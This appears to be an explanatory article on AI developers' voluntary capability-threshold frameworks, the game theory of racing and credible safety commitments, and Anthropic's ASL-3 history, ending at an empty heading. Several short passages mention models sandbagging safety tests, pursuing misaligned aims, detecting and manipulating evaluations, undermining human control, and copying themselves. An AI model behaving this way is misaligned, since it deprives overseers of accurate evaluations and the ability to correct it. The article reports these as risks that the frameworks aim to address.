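# Capability thresholds and safety requirements in AI developers' voluntary frameworks

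## What a capability threshold commitment is

A capability threshold commitment is an AI developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place once its models can do certain dangerous things. The developer publishes the dangerous abilities and the matching safeguards in advance, tests its models for those abilities, and promises to hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready. Such promises are also called if-then commitments. The best-known sets of these commitments are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies adopted them voluntarily and have since rewritten them.

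The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached it if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. For a model with that ability, the policy required two sets of safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). One had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model. The other had to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by attackers without state backing.

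Under this obligation, Anthropic first had to check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. If so, it had to run the full tests and determine whether the model was far enough below the threshold to keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. If Anthropic could not show that, it had to put ASL-3 safeguards in place, check that they worked, and confirm that the model did not need stronger ones before releasing it. If ASL-3 was not ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk by other means in the meantime. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has nearly the same threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do.

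### The threat model and the threshold

Every such rule starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, described one in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Few people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. A model that could take the expert's place would give every determined user such a coach. But Karnofsky noted that experiments on whether such coaching works were still under way, and that strict controls on materials and DNA synthesis might stop even a well-coached novice from making the weapons.

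The threshold turns this account into a level of ability. In Karnofsky's illustrative version, an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months has a better than 10 percent chance of success. The companies' thresholds for the same danger contain no such numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each field it tracks. High marks an ability that significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical marks one that creates a danger with no ready precedent. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the corresponding Critical Capability Level when its help to "low to medium resourced actors" adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world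 without generative AI. Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" give each company considerable discretion in deciding whether its own model has reached a threshold.

Other rules follow the same pattern for other dangers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the dangers they most often covered were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

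Computing power would be easier to measure than any of these abilities. Anthropic used it in 2025, but only to decide when to test. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Computing power would be a poor trigger for the safeguards themselves, because the amount needed for a given ability keeps changing. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning were unlocking new abilities with less training. A threshold based on computing power would miss dangerous models that were trained efficiently, and would require expensive safeguards for large models that were harmless.

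Waiting for observed harm has a different defect, which is that the first clear evidence of some dangers may be a catastrophe. OpenAI tracks only capabilities that could lead to harm of this kind. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The argument does not cover every risk from AI. Karnofsky accepted that for risks that build up over many small incidents, noticing and reacting may work better than making commitments in advance.

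### What tests can establish

The most direct test would be to give capable people with no relevant expertise laboratory equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can safely run this experiment, but Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay describes several substitutes. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties but involve a harmless pathogen. They can also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel, see where novices most need help, and turn those moments into quick automated tests. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

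These tests are useful because they are easier than the real task. If anyone able to coach a novice through an entire weapons project could also answer hard questions about laboratory technique, then a model that fails those questions is very unlikely to be an adequate coach. Failure is therefore fairly good evidence that the model is below the threshold. Passing is only weak evidence that a model is above it, because the project also requires other skills, such as diagnosing faults from a blurry photograph or knowing which step will go wrong next.

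A model's failure on a test counts as evidence that it lacks an ability only if the testers got the best out of it. Different prompts, extra training or better tools can bring out abilities that a first round of tests missed, and OpenAI regards any single round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It therefore tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous questions. It also studies "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a safety test than in real use. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, since it may do well because the answers were in its training data.

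Developers allow for some of this with a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Anthropic at first aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, but dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to its changelog, the science of testing could not support a precise one.

As models improve, the easy tests stop being informative. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough for a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available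 by the time they finish.

The outcome in that zone depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had passed the threshold whenever it could not show that the model was sufficiently below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stronger safeguards although it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Google applies the same standard to one of its lower thresholds, which covers models that may be able to evade oversight. A model meets this threshold when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. The difficulty also arises outside biology. In a February 2026 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its newest model could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling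 this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Acting when a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold is prudent, but it has two drawbacks. The first is false alarms, a concern that METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early account of how such rules should work, had already raised. The second is that an uncertain result is less likely to persuade others. Anthropic had meant to use the crossing of a threshold as evidence that governments and rival companies should act too, but found that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

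### Three kinds of safeguard

Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop users from getting dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse, run separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, ban offenders, and reserve some abilities for vetted customers. The persistent problem is the "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around the refusals.

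Security safeguards protect the model's weights. Anyone who has a copy can train away the model's refusals and run it without monitoring, so protection against misuse does little if the weights are easy to steal. The same problem arises with "open" models, whose weights the developer publishes. With current methods, a rule requiring reliable protection against misuse would in effect forbid publishing the weights of a model above the threshold. Karnofsky considered it an open question whether the benefits of open models would sometimes outweigh the concern about misuse.

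A third group of safeguards deals with harm that no user asked for. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and refusals and server security do little to stop it once the company's own staff have given it sensitive tasks. According to OpenAI, a developer could argue that the model cannot carry out such harm on its own, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch the harm in time, or that the model has no access to the means of doing damage. This is the least settled of the three areas. A company can hire people to attack its filters or network and count how often they succeed, but evidence about a model's aims comes largely from its behaviour in tests, which Anthropic notes models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate.

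### When the safeguards fall due

A rule can apply before a developer trains a model further, lets its own staff use it, or releases it to the public. The timing greatly affects the burden on the developer, because a condition on release delays revenue while a condition on training can stop the company's research. The table compares METR's 2023 example with the rules in OpenAI's 2025 framework and Google's 2026 framework.

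| Threshold | Further training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, biological weapons | No more models with this ability until the weights are secure | Reliable protection against misuse | Reliable protection against misuse |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Security controls | Security controls only | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks, High | Security controls | Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale use | Safeguards against misuse |
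| OpenAI, all fields, Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Additional safeguards, whatever the release plans | Additional safeguards |
| Google, CBRN weapons | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security only | Acceptable remaining risk of misuse |
| Google, automated AI research | Adequate security for the weights | Acceptable remaining risk, for high-risk uses | Acceptable remaining risk |

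METR wanted a developer without reliable protection against misuse to withhold the model even from its own employees. Google asks for less because it judges that background checks and access restrictions are adequate protection against staff who might misuse a model to make weapons. For automated AI research, both shift their concern to use inside the developer, since a model can speed up the building of its successors even if it is never sold.

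### Who decides, and what follows

Someone has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight duties. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". At all three companies, then, the people who first judge whether a model has reached a vague threshold work for a company that stands to gain from releasing it.

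The last part of the rule, the consequence if the safeguards are not ready, varies most in wording. Karnofsky's example rule bars the developer from releasing the model or even storing it. METR asked developers to say whether they were prepared to pause, indefinitely if an ability was dangerous enough. Anthropic's 2025 promise to reduce the risk by interim means was more flexible. Without a consequence, the rest of the rule is a testing programme, which is useful but requires a company to give up very little.

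### Origins in 2023

The idea was developed at METR, then called ARC Evals, where much of the thinking came from the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on September 19, 2023, a week before METR published its own explanation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and in the accompanying announcement Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating it. OpenAI followed in December with a framework marked "Beta", which had four risk levels. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Karnofsky's essay, which presented if-then commitments as a general tool for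 companies and regulators, followed that September.

Such commitments appealed partly because people who disagreed about AI's dangers could agree on the rule. People who expected dangerous abilities soon could expect safeguards soon, while those who thought the danger remote could expect developers to do little more than some testing. METR also wanted the policies to serve as practice for regulation, and did not think voluntary promises would be enough.

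METR also recognized that the scheme could fail if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead, which might leave the world no safer or even worse off. It therefore proposed an exception that would let a developer continue if it had tried everything else and said openly that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky suggested a similar exception, and warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". For much the same reason, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It argues that if one developer pauses and the others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

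METR thought that adopting a good policy should be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave, and Anthropic hoped that its example would start a "race to the top" in which companies competed to have better safeguards. But a self-imposed policy changes the incentives to race only if customers, rivals or governments treat the developer differently because of it, or if breaking the promise would hurt the developer more than keeping it. Otherwise the policy only announces what the developer intends to do, and a company that stops still loses ground to those that carry on.

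## When a self-imposed rule changes a competitor's incentives

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when one developer's promise gives another a reason to act differently. Much depends on what the developer gives up by making the promise and what it would lose by breaking it. With cheap talk, the speaker loses nothing either way, so listeners have little reason to believe anyone who would gain by misleading them.

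*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a promise that the promiser either cannot break or would be significantly worse off for breaking. It is credible when others believe that the promiser will follow through. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up some of one's own options can be an advantage, because it changes what others expect and therefore what they choose.

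A costly signal reveals intent because it would not be worth sending for anyone who lacked that intent. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 analysis of job markets. In Spence's model, employers cannot observe an applicant's ability, but they can observe education, which is harder for less able people to acquire. A safety framework could be cheap talk, a commitment or a costly signal, depending on what the developer would lose by breaking it and how much the safeguards cost.

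### A promise that the rival exploits

Suppose two developers have each trained a model that has reached a capability threshold, and neither has its safeguards ready. Each can hold (wait for the safeguards) or race (go ahead without them). A developer's payoff is what it gains or loses from its choice, given what the other does. It covers everything the developer cares about, including revenue, market position and its own losses in a catastrophe. The invented numbers below describe two different situations.

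| What the developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the holder | 3 for the racer, 0 for the holder |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held.

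Suppose one developer publishes a rule that it will hold, and breaking the rule reduces its payoff by c. Racing then earns it 4 - c if its rival holds and 1 - c if its rival races, while holding still earns 3 and 0. If c is greater than 1, holding is better in both cases, so the promise is credible. But the rival's payoffs haven't changed. It can earn 4 by racing against a developer that holds, or 3 by holding too, so it races. The committed developer ends up with 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without the rule.

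*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a more detailed model and reaches a slightly less bleak result. In the model, AI laboratories divide their resources between research, safety and serving customers. When one laboratory cuts research to 0.06 percent of its resources, the level in the model's coordinated outcome, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop that is 27 percent as large as if the same limit applied to every laboratory.

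### A promise that the rival follows

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Here a developer prefers to hold if its rival holds, because holding earns it 4 and racing alone earns 3. Developers might have these payoffs if an accident with either company's model would ruin both. But holding alone earns 0, so a developer that expects its rival to race will race too. Mutual holding and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

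The equilibrium they reach depends on trust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives the general condition that a company cooperates if doing so has the higher expected value, given the probability p that the other company will cooperate. In the stag hunt, holding is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 - p), so a developer holds if p is above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding is worth 3p and racing is worth 4p + (1 - p), or 3p + 1. Racing is worth 1 more whatever the value of p, so no amount of trust makes holding the better choice.

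A binding promise can create the trust that the stag hunt requires. If the penalty c for breaking the promise is greater than 2, the promiser will hold even against a rival that races, because racing would yield 2 - c, which is less than the 0 it gets from holding. The rival knows this and holds too, since holding yields 4 and racing yields 3. Both developers then get 4, and neither incurs the penalty. A smaller penalty also helps. If c is 1, the promiser will hold if it thinks its rival is more than 1/3 likely to hold, compared with 2/3 without a penalty.

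The penalty lowers the promiser's own reward for racing, but for the rival it changes only how much they trust the promiser. That is enough in games where distrust is the obstacle. In games where the rival would rather race alone, the rival's own payoffs have to change. Askell and colleagues list four changes that favour cooperation: a larger reward for mutual restraint, a smaller loss from being the only one to show restraint, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a larger loss when everyone races.

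### Which game developers are playing

How a self-imposed rule changes a competitor's incentives probably depends on what the rule requires. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in strategic games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A developer could plausibly be in both at once. It might willingly run a filter against biological misuse if its rivals did the same, but still want to overtake them if they stopped training.

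Company leaders have described preferences that fit the stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these remarks to suggest that each company would slow down only if its rivals did. The remarks are weak evidence, though, because a chief executive who meant to race could have made them without giving anything up.

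The probability of catastrophe also affects developers' incentives, because a developer that expects racing to destroy its own business has less to gain from racing alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay published by a philosophy teacher in August 2026, includes sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of that probability.

An early model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows how competition can outweigh this fear. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.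 The value it puts on a rival's success depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as the team's own.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance when

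safety = maximum capability / (enmity × number of teams),

with safety never going above 1. When maximum capability and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, and the teams choose their safety once. They cannot bind themselves or respond to each other's precautions, so the model shows why a rule might be needed but cannot show whether one would work.

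*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most tasks. In the model, companies shift resources towards speed when the industry is split among more companies. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Devices that let companies commit themselves improve welfare in some of the environments studied, but not all.

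Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than the companies can develop AI at full speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, and it would end both companies' profits. The outcome depends on the level of risk:

- **Low risk:** Both companies race, and both earn more this way than if they kept pace with safety. The companies count only their own profits, so a race that suits them may still be bad for everyone else.
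- **Intermediate risk:** Racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.
- **High risk:** Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a company can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example with intermediate risk, the leading company slows down until its rival catches up, then races again. If the rival races throughout, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. This small loss is enough to make slowing down alone a mistake. If the rival also slows down, both companies do better than in a race. Faster progress on safety widens the range of conditions in which restraint is an equilibrium. This gives a developer with a capability threshold a reason to start work on safeguards long before a model reaches that threshold.

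A developer's position in the race can also affect its choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move and to whether they were ahead or behind, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between states, includes the capability gap for a similar reason, since a state that is ahead can pause from a position of strength while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners. A leading company's promise may therefore have the least effect on rivals that are behind, which most need to change.

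### Conditional promises and the need to verify

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer can do better by promising to hold if its rival holds and to race otherwise. Suppose the developer can observe the rival's choice and respond in time. The rival then gets 3 if it holds, because both hold, and 1 if it races, because both race, so it holds. Under an unconditional promise to hold, the rival could have earned 4 by racing.

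Promises still need a penalty c of more than 1, as before, because a promiser whose rival holds could earn 4 by breaking its word. The threat to race needs no penalty, since a developer facing a racer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included provisions about rivals' conduct in their frameworks. Fudenberg and Koh show that a similar threat can sustain restraint over time. In their September model, two companies keep pace with safety until one stops doing so, and then both race forever.

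The threat to race in response stops working if a race would be too dangerous. Suppose mutual racing earned each developer -1 instead of 1. A promiser whose rival raced would then prefer to hold and get 0, and the rival, knowing this, would race and get 4. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the same difficulty between governments. In one scenario, a race begun at the start of a pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leading government would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival that breaks the pause, so monitoring cannot deter the rival. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race survivable.

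Conditional promises also depend on accurate observation. Suppose each developer misreads the other's conduct with probability e. A rival that holds gets 3 if the promiser sees this correctly and 0 if the promiser races by mistake, for an average of 3 - 3e. A rival that races gets 1 if the promiser notices and 4 if it does not, for an average of 1 + 3e. The rival therefore does better by holding only if e is below 1/3. If the promiser is wrong one time in ten, the rival averages 2.7 by holding and 1.3 by racing, so it holds. If the promiser is wrong four times in ten, the averages are 1.8 for holding and 2.2 for racing, so the rival races.

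Mistakes do less damage in the stag hunt. The same calculation gives 4 - 4e for holding and 2 + e for racing, so holding is better when e is below 2/5. A developer could also make an unconditional promise, which would not require it to monitor its rival. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulations, misjudging a partner's intentions matters less in the stag hunt, because nobody gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates.

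A developer that wants its restraint to depend on others needs a way to check what they do. This is difficult because outsiders can see a public release but not a model that a company is training or using internally. When Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before each company could see the other's progress, restraint became harder to sustain, because a company could speed up in secret and keep its lead even after its rival responded. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint could survive only if the delay was short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

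But better monitoring does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models companies that cannot start again once they stop. It finds that slow detection can lead to a race that ends in certain disaster, but faster detection also gives each company less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first. When the companies trust each other moderately, improving monitoring can remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further improvement restores it.

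Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger. With two teams, and with maximum capability and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent when teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know their rivals'. But teams in this model never learn how careful their rivals are, and they cannot reward a rival's caution. A developer's framework can reveal both its capability and its caution. Evidence that its safeguards work can help others trust it, but news that its model is close to a threshold may convince them that they need to hurry.

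### What safeguards reveal about a developer

Rivals and customers may not know whether a developer is careful. Suppose being believed careful is worth 2 to any developer, but a careful developer loses 1 by adopting strong safeguards and a careless one loses 3. The careless developer might lose more because it would have to give up releases that a careful one would have delayed anyway. Adopting the safeguards then gives a careful developer a net gain of 2 - 1 = 1 and a careless one a net loss of 3 - 2 = 1. Only the careful developer adopts them, so rivals and customers can tell which kind a developer is by whether it does.

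Publishing a safety document costs both developers almost nothing, so both will publish one, and readers will learn nothing about either from it. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of companies' environmental ratings, takes the same condition from Spence, that a signal is informative only if low-quality firms find it too expensive to imitate. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) adds that generative AI has made sophisticated claims about a company's technology easy to write whether or not the technology exists. The relevant property is how easily a developer can send the signal without doing what it stands for, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "fakeability".

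The result also depends on the size of the reward. If being believed careful were worth 4, the careless developer would gain 1 by adopting the safeguards, and adoption would no longer distinguish the two. The public would still be safer, because both developers would have the safeguards. But when every company publishes a document, the public learns nothing and gains no protection.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "costly signal" more broadly, for any statement or action that will cause the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. This definition includes commitments as well as Spence's signals. The study distinguishes four mechanisms. "Tying hands" means making a public promise that is embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, as with a large investment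 in testing facilities. Installment costs are incurred over time, as with continued verification. Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them later, as with research into models that are easier to interpret. A published framework mainly ties the developer's hands, while building and running the safeguards imposes the other kinds of cost.

The study applies these ideas to two releases of language models. Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude until another company offered a similarly capable product. The study treats this delay as an installment cost that showed a willingness to avoid a rush. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, which researchers received well. The account was less successful as a signal of the company's commitment to safety, because observers judged OpenAI more by ChatGPT, which it had hurried out four months earlier.

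### What could supply the penalty

So far the penalty has been a number, c. In practice it would have to come from people who can tell when a developer breaks its rule and can punish it. Customers could leave, but Askell and colleagues point out that they can punish a developer for an unsafe product only if they can tell it is unsafe, which is hard with complex AI systems. Customers also care most about harm to themselves. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses pay an AI provider for extra safety training because it lowers their own costs, even though the provider faces no liability or damage to its reputation. But most victims of a weapon made with a model's help would never have been the model's customers.

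Staff are better informed than outsiders, and a developer that loses skilled researchers to a competitor also strengthens that competitor. Employees at technology companies have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build, as Askell and colleagues noted in 2019. But many also own shares, so they stand to gain if the company wins the race. A board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores the rule, provided that it learns of the breach and is independent enough to act. Courts can impose penalties when a law or contract makes the promise binding, as some recent laws do. Ordinary liability is a weaker deterrent to the worst disasters, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

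Other developers could also punish a breach. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a population of developers that copy successful strategies. Unsafe development is faster but may end in a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained. When unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, safety would be better for the group, but developers drift towards taking risks. At lower risks the group does better with unsafe development, and at higher risks developers choose safety on their own.

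Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers pledge to act safely. A pledge counts only if both make it, and a developer that breaks it loses speed as punishment. The pledges make safe development more common in the range where it is needed, without holding back development when the risk is low, because developers that refuse to pledge go unpunished. But when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers make the pledge and race anyway. The pledges work in the model because somebody enforces them, but it is less clear how one AI company could slow down another. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead.

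Experience in other industries also suggests that enforcement matters. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry inspects itself, with Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. The nuclear scheme has the better record, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions.

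Whatever its source, the penalty for racing must grow with the gain from racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty just above 1 was enough because racing alone earned only 1 more than holding together. If AI became so valuable that a lone racer could earn 10, the penalty would have to be more than 7. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, identify this problem in promises between states. A government could show restraint until AI gave it overwhelming power, at which point the usual penalty for breaking its word would be small compared with the gain. A company's promise could weaken in the same way, since the models that cross the highest thresholds are likely to be worth the most.

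### How one developer's rule can change its rivals' payoffs

A rule can also work by making racing less attractive to others. Suppose skilled researchers prefer careful companies, so a developer racing against a careful rival loses 1.5 because it finds recruiting harder. In the prisoner's dilemma, its payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding. The game is now a stag hunt, in which one developer's credible promise to hold can lead the other to hold too.

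This is the logic of the "race to the top" that Anthropic hoped to start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks it works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

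Rivals can also learn from a developer's example. Before anyone has built a safeguard, a company can argue that building it is impossible or that it would make the product too slow or annoying to use. A working safeguard weakens that argument, and if the developer publishes its methods, others can adopt them at a lower cost. Lawmakers can also use the rule as a model. A law can change incentives far more than one company's example can, because it can penalize every developer that races, including those that made no promise.

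A promise might make developers mind losing the race less. OpenAI pledged in 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. If teams believed such a pledge, it would correspond to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and so to safer choices.

The evidence for the race to the top is limited. Amodei is defending his own company's strategy, and he does not name the practices that rivals adopted or say how much they cost. Competition for staff and customers seems most likely to spread safeguards that outsiders can see and that cost little relative to their benefit to a company's reputation. An indefinite pause is much more expensive. Amodei also accepts that the approach works best for a leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic's own progress may therefore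 create some of the pressure that its example relieves.

### When the author can rewrite the rule

A large penalty for breaking a rule does little to deter a developer that can change the rule first. If its framework forbids releasing a model, a company can raise the threshold or weaken the required safeguard, then release the model in compliance with the new version. The effective penalty is therefore the smaller of the penalties for breaking the rule and for rewriting it. A developer in the prisoner's dilemma that would lose 5 by breaking the rule but only 0.5 by rewriting it will rewrite it and race.

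The usual reply is that rewriting a public rule can also harm the developer. Staff who joined because of the old version may object or leave, journalists can compare the two texts, and rivals and lawmakers may trust the developer's next promise less. But this harm is uncertain, because developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks as they learn more about testing, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a change corrects a rule or weakens it. Several small changes may also attract less attention than one large one.

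The people who make the promise can also change. Patell and Guest note that standard theories of signalling assume a state's intentions stay fixed, although its leaders may be replaced or come to want different things. Similarly, an expensive safeguard may be good evidence that a company's current managers are careful, but it is weaker evidence about whoever will be in charge when a much more capable model is ready.

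Unlike a secret breach, a public rewrite of the rule lets rivals know that the developer has changed course. Rivals that promised to hold back only while the developer does can then respond before it gains a long lead. They get no such warning if the developer keeps the text but quietly adopts a narrower reading of a word such as "significantly".

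## Anthropic switches on its ASL-3 protections, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's policy was first seriously tested in May 2025, when the company wanted to release a model that it could not show was below the policy's CBRN weapons threshold. By then Anthropic had revised the policy three times, most recently eight days before the release.

### The promises of September 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, whose information about weapons was either available through a search engine or too unreliable to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human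 help. The threshold for those early signs was a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level had containment measures, mainly security for the weights, and deployment measures against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training if the containment measures were not ready and to delay release if the deployment measures were not. The promise applied "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply".

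Anthropic planned to catch models before they became dangerous by testing them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to account for improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for tests that a model would trigger while still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the real threshold. A model that did not trigger them in one round should therefore still have been below the threshold after the next fourfold increase. If a model triggered a test before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. It could resume training with new tests if the old ones turned out to be too cautious. If the model had already exceeded the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

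In a footnote, Anthropic said it would compare its models with a world without other advanced AI, so a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards would still need them if competitors were already selling something just as dangerous. Because this promise did not depend on what rivals did, a rival could exploit it by racing. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. A company that can afford to pause loses less by keeping its safety promises, which makes them easier to believe, but Anthropic did not say how long a pause it could afford.

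### Three revisions in seven months

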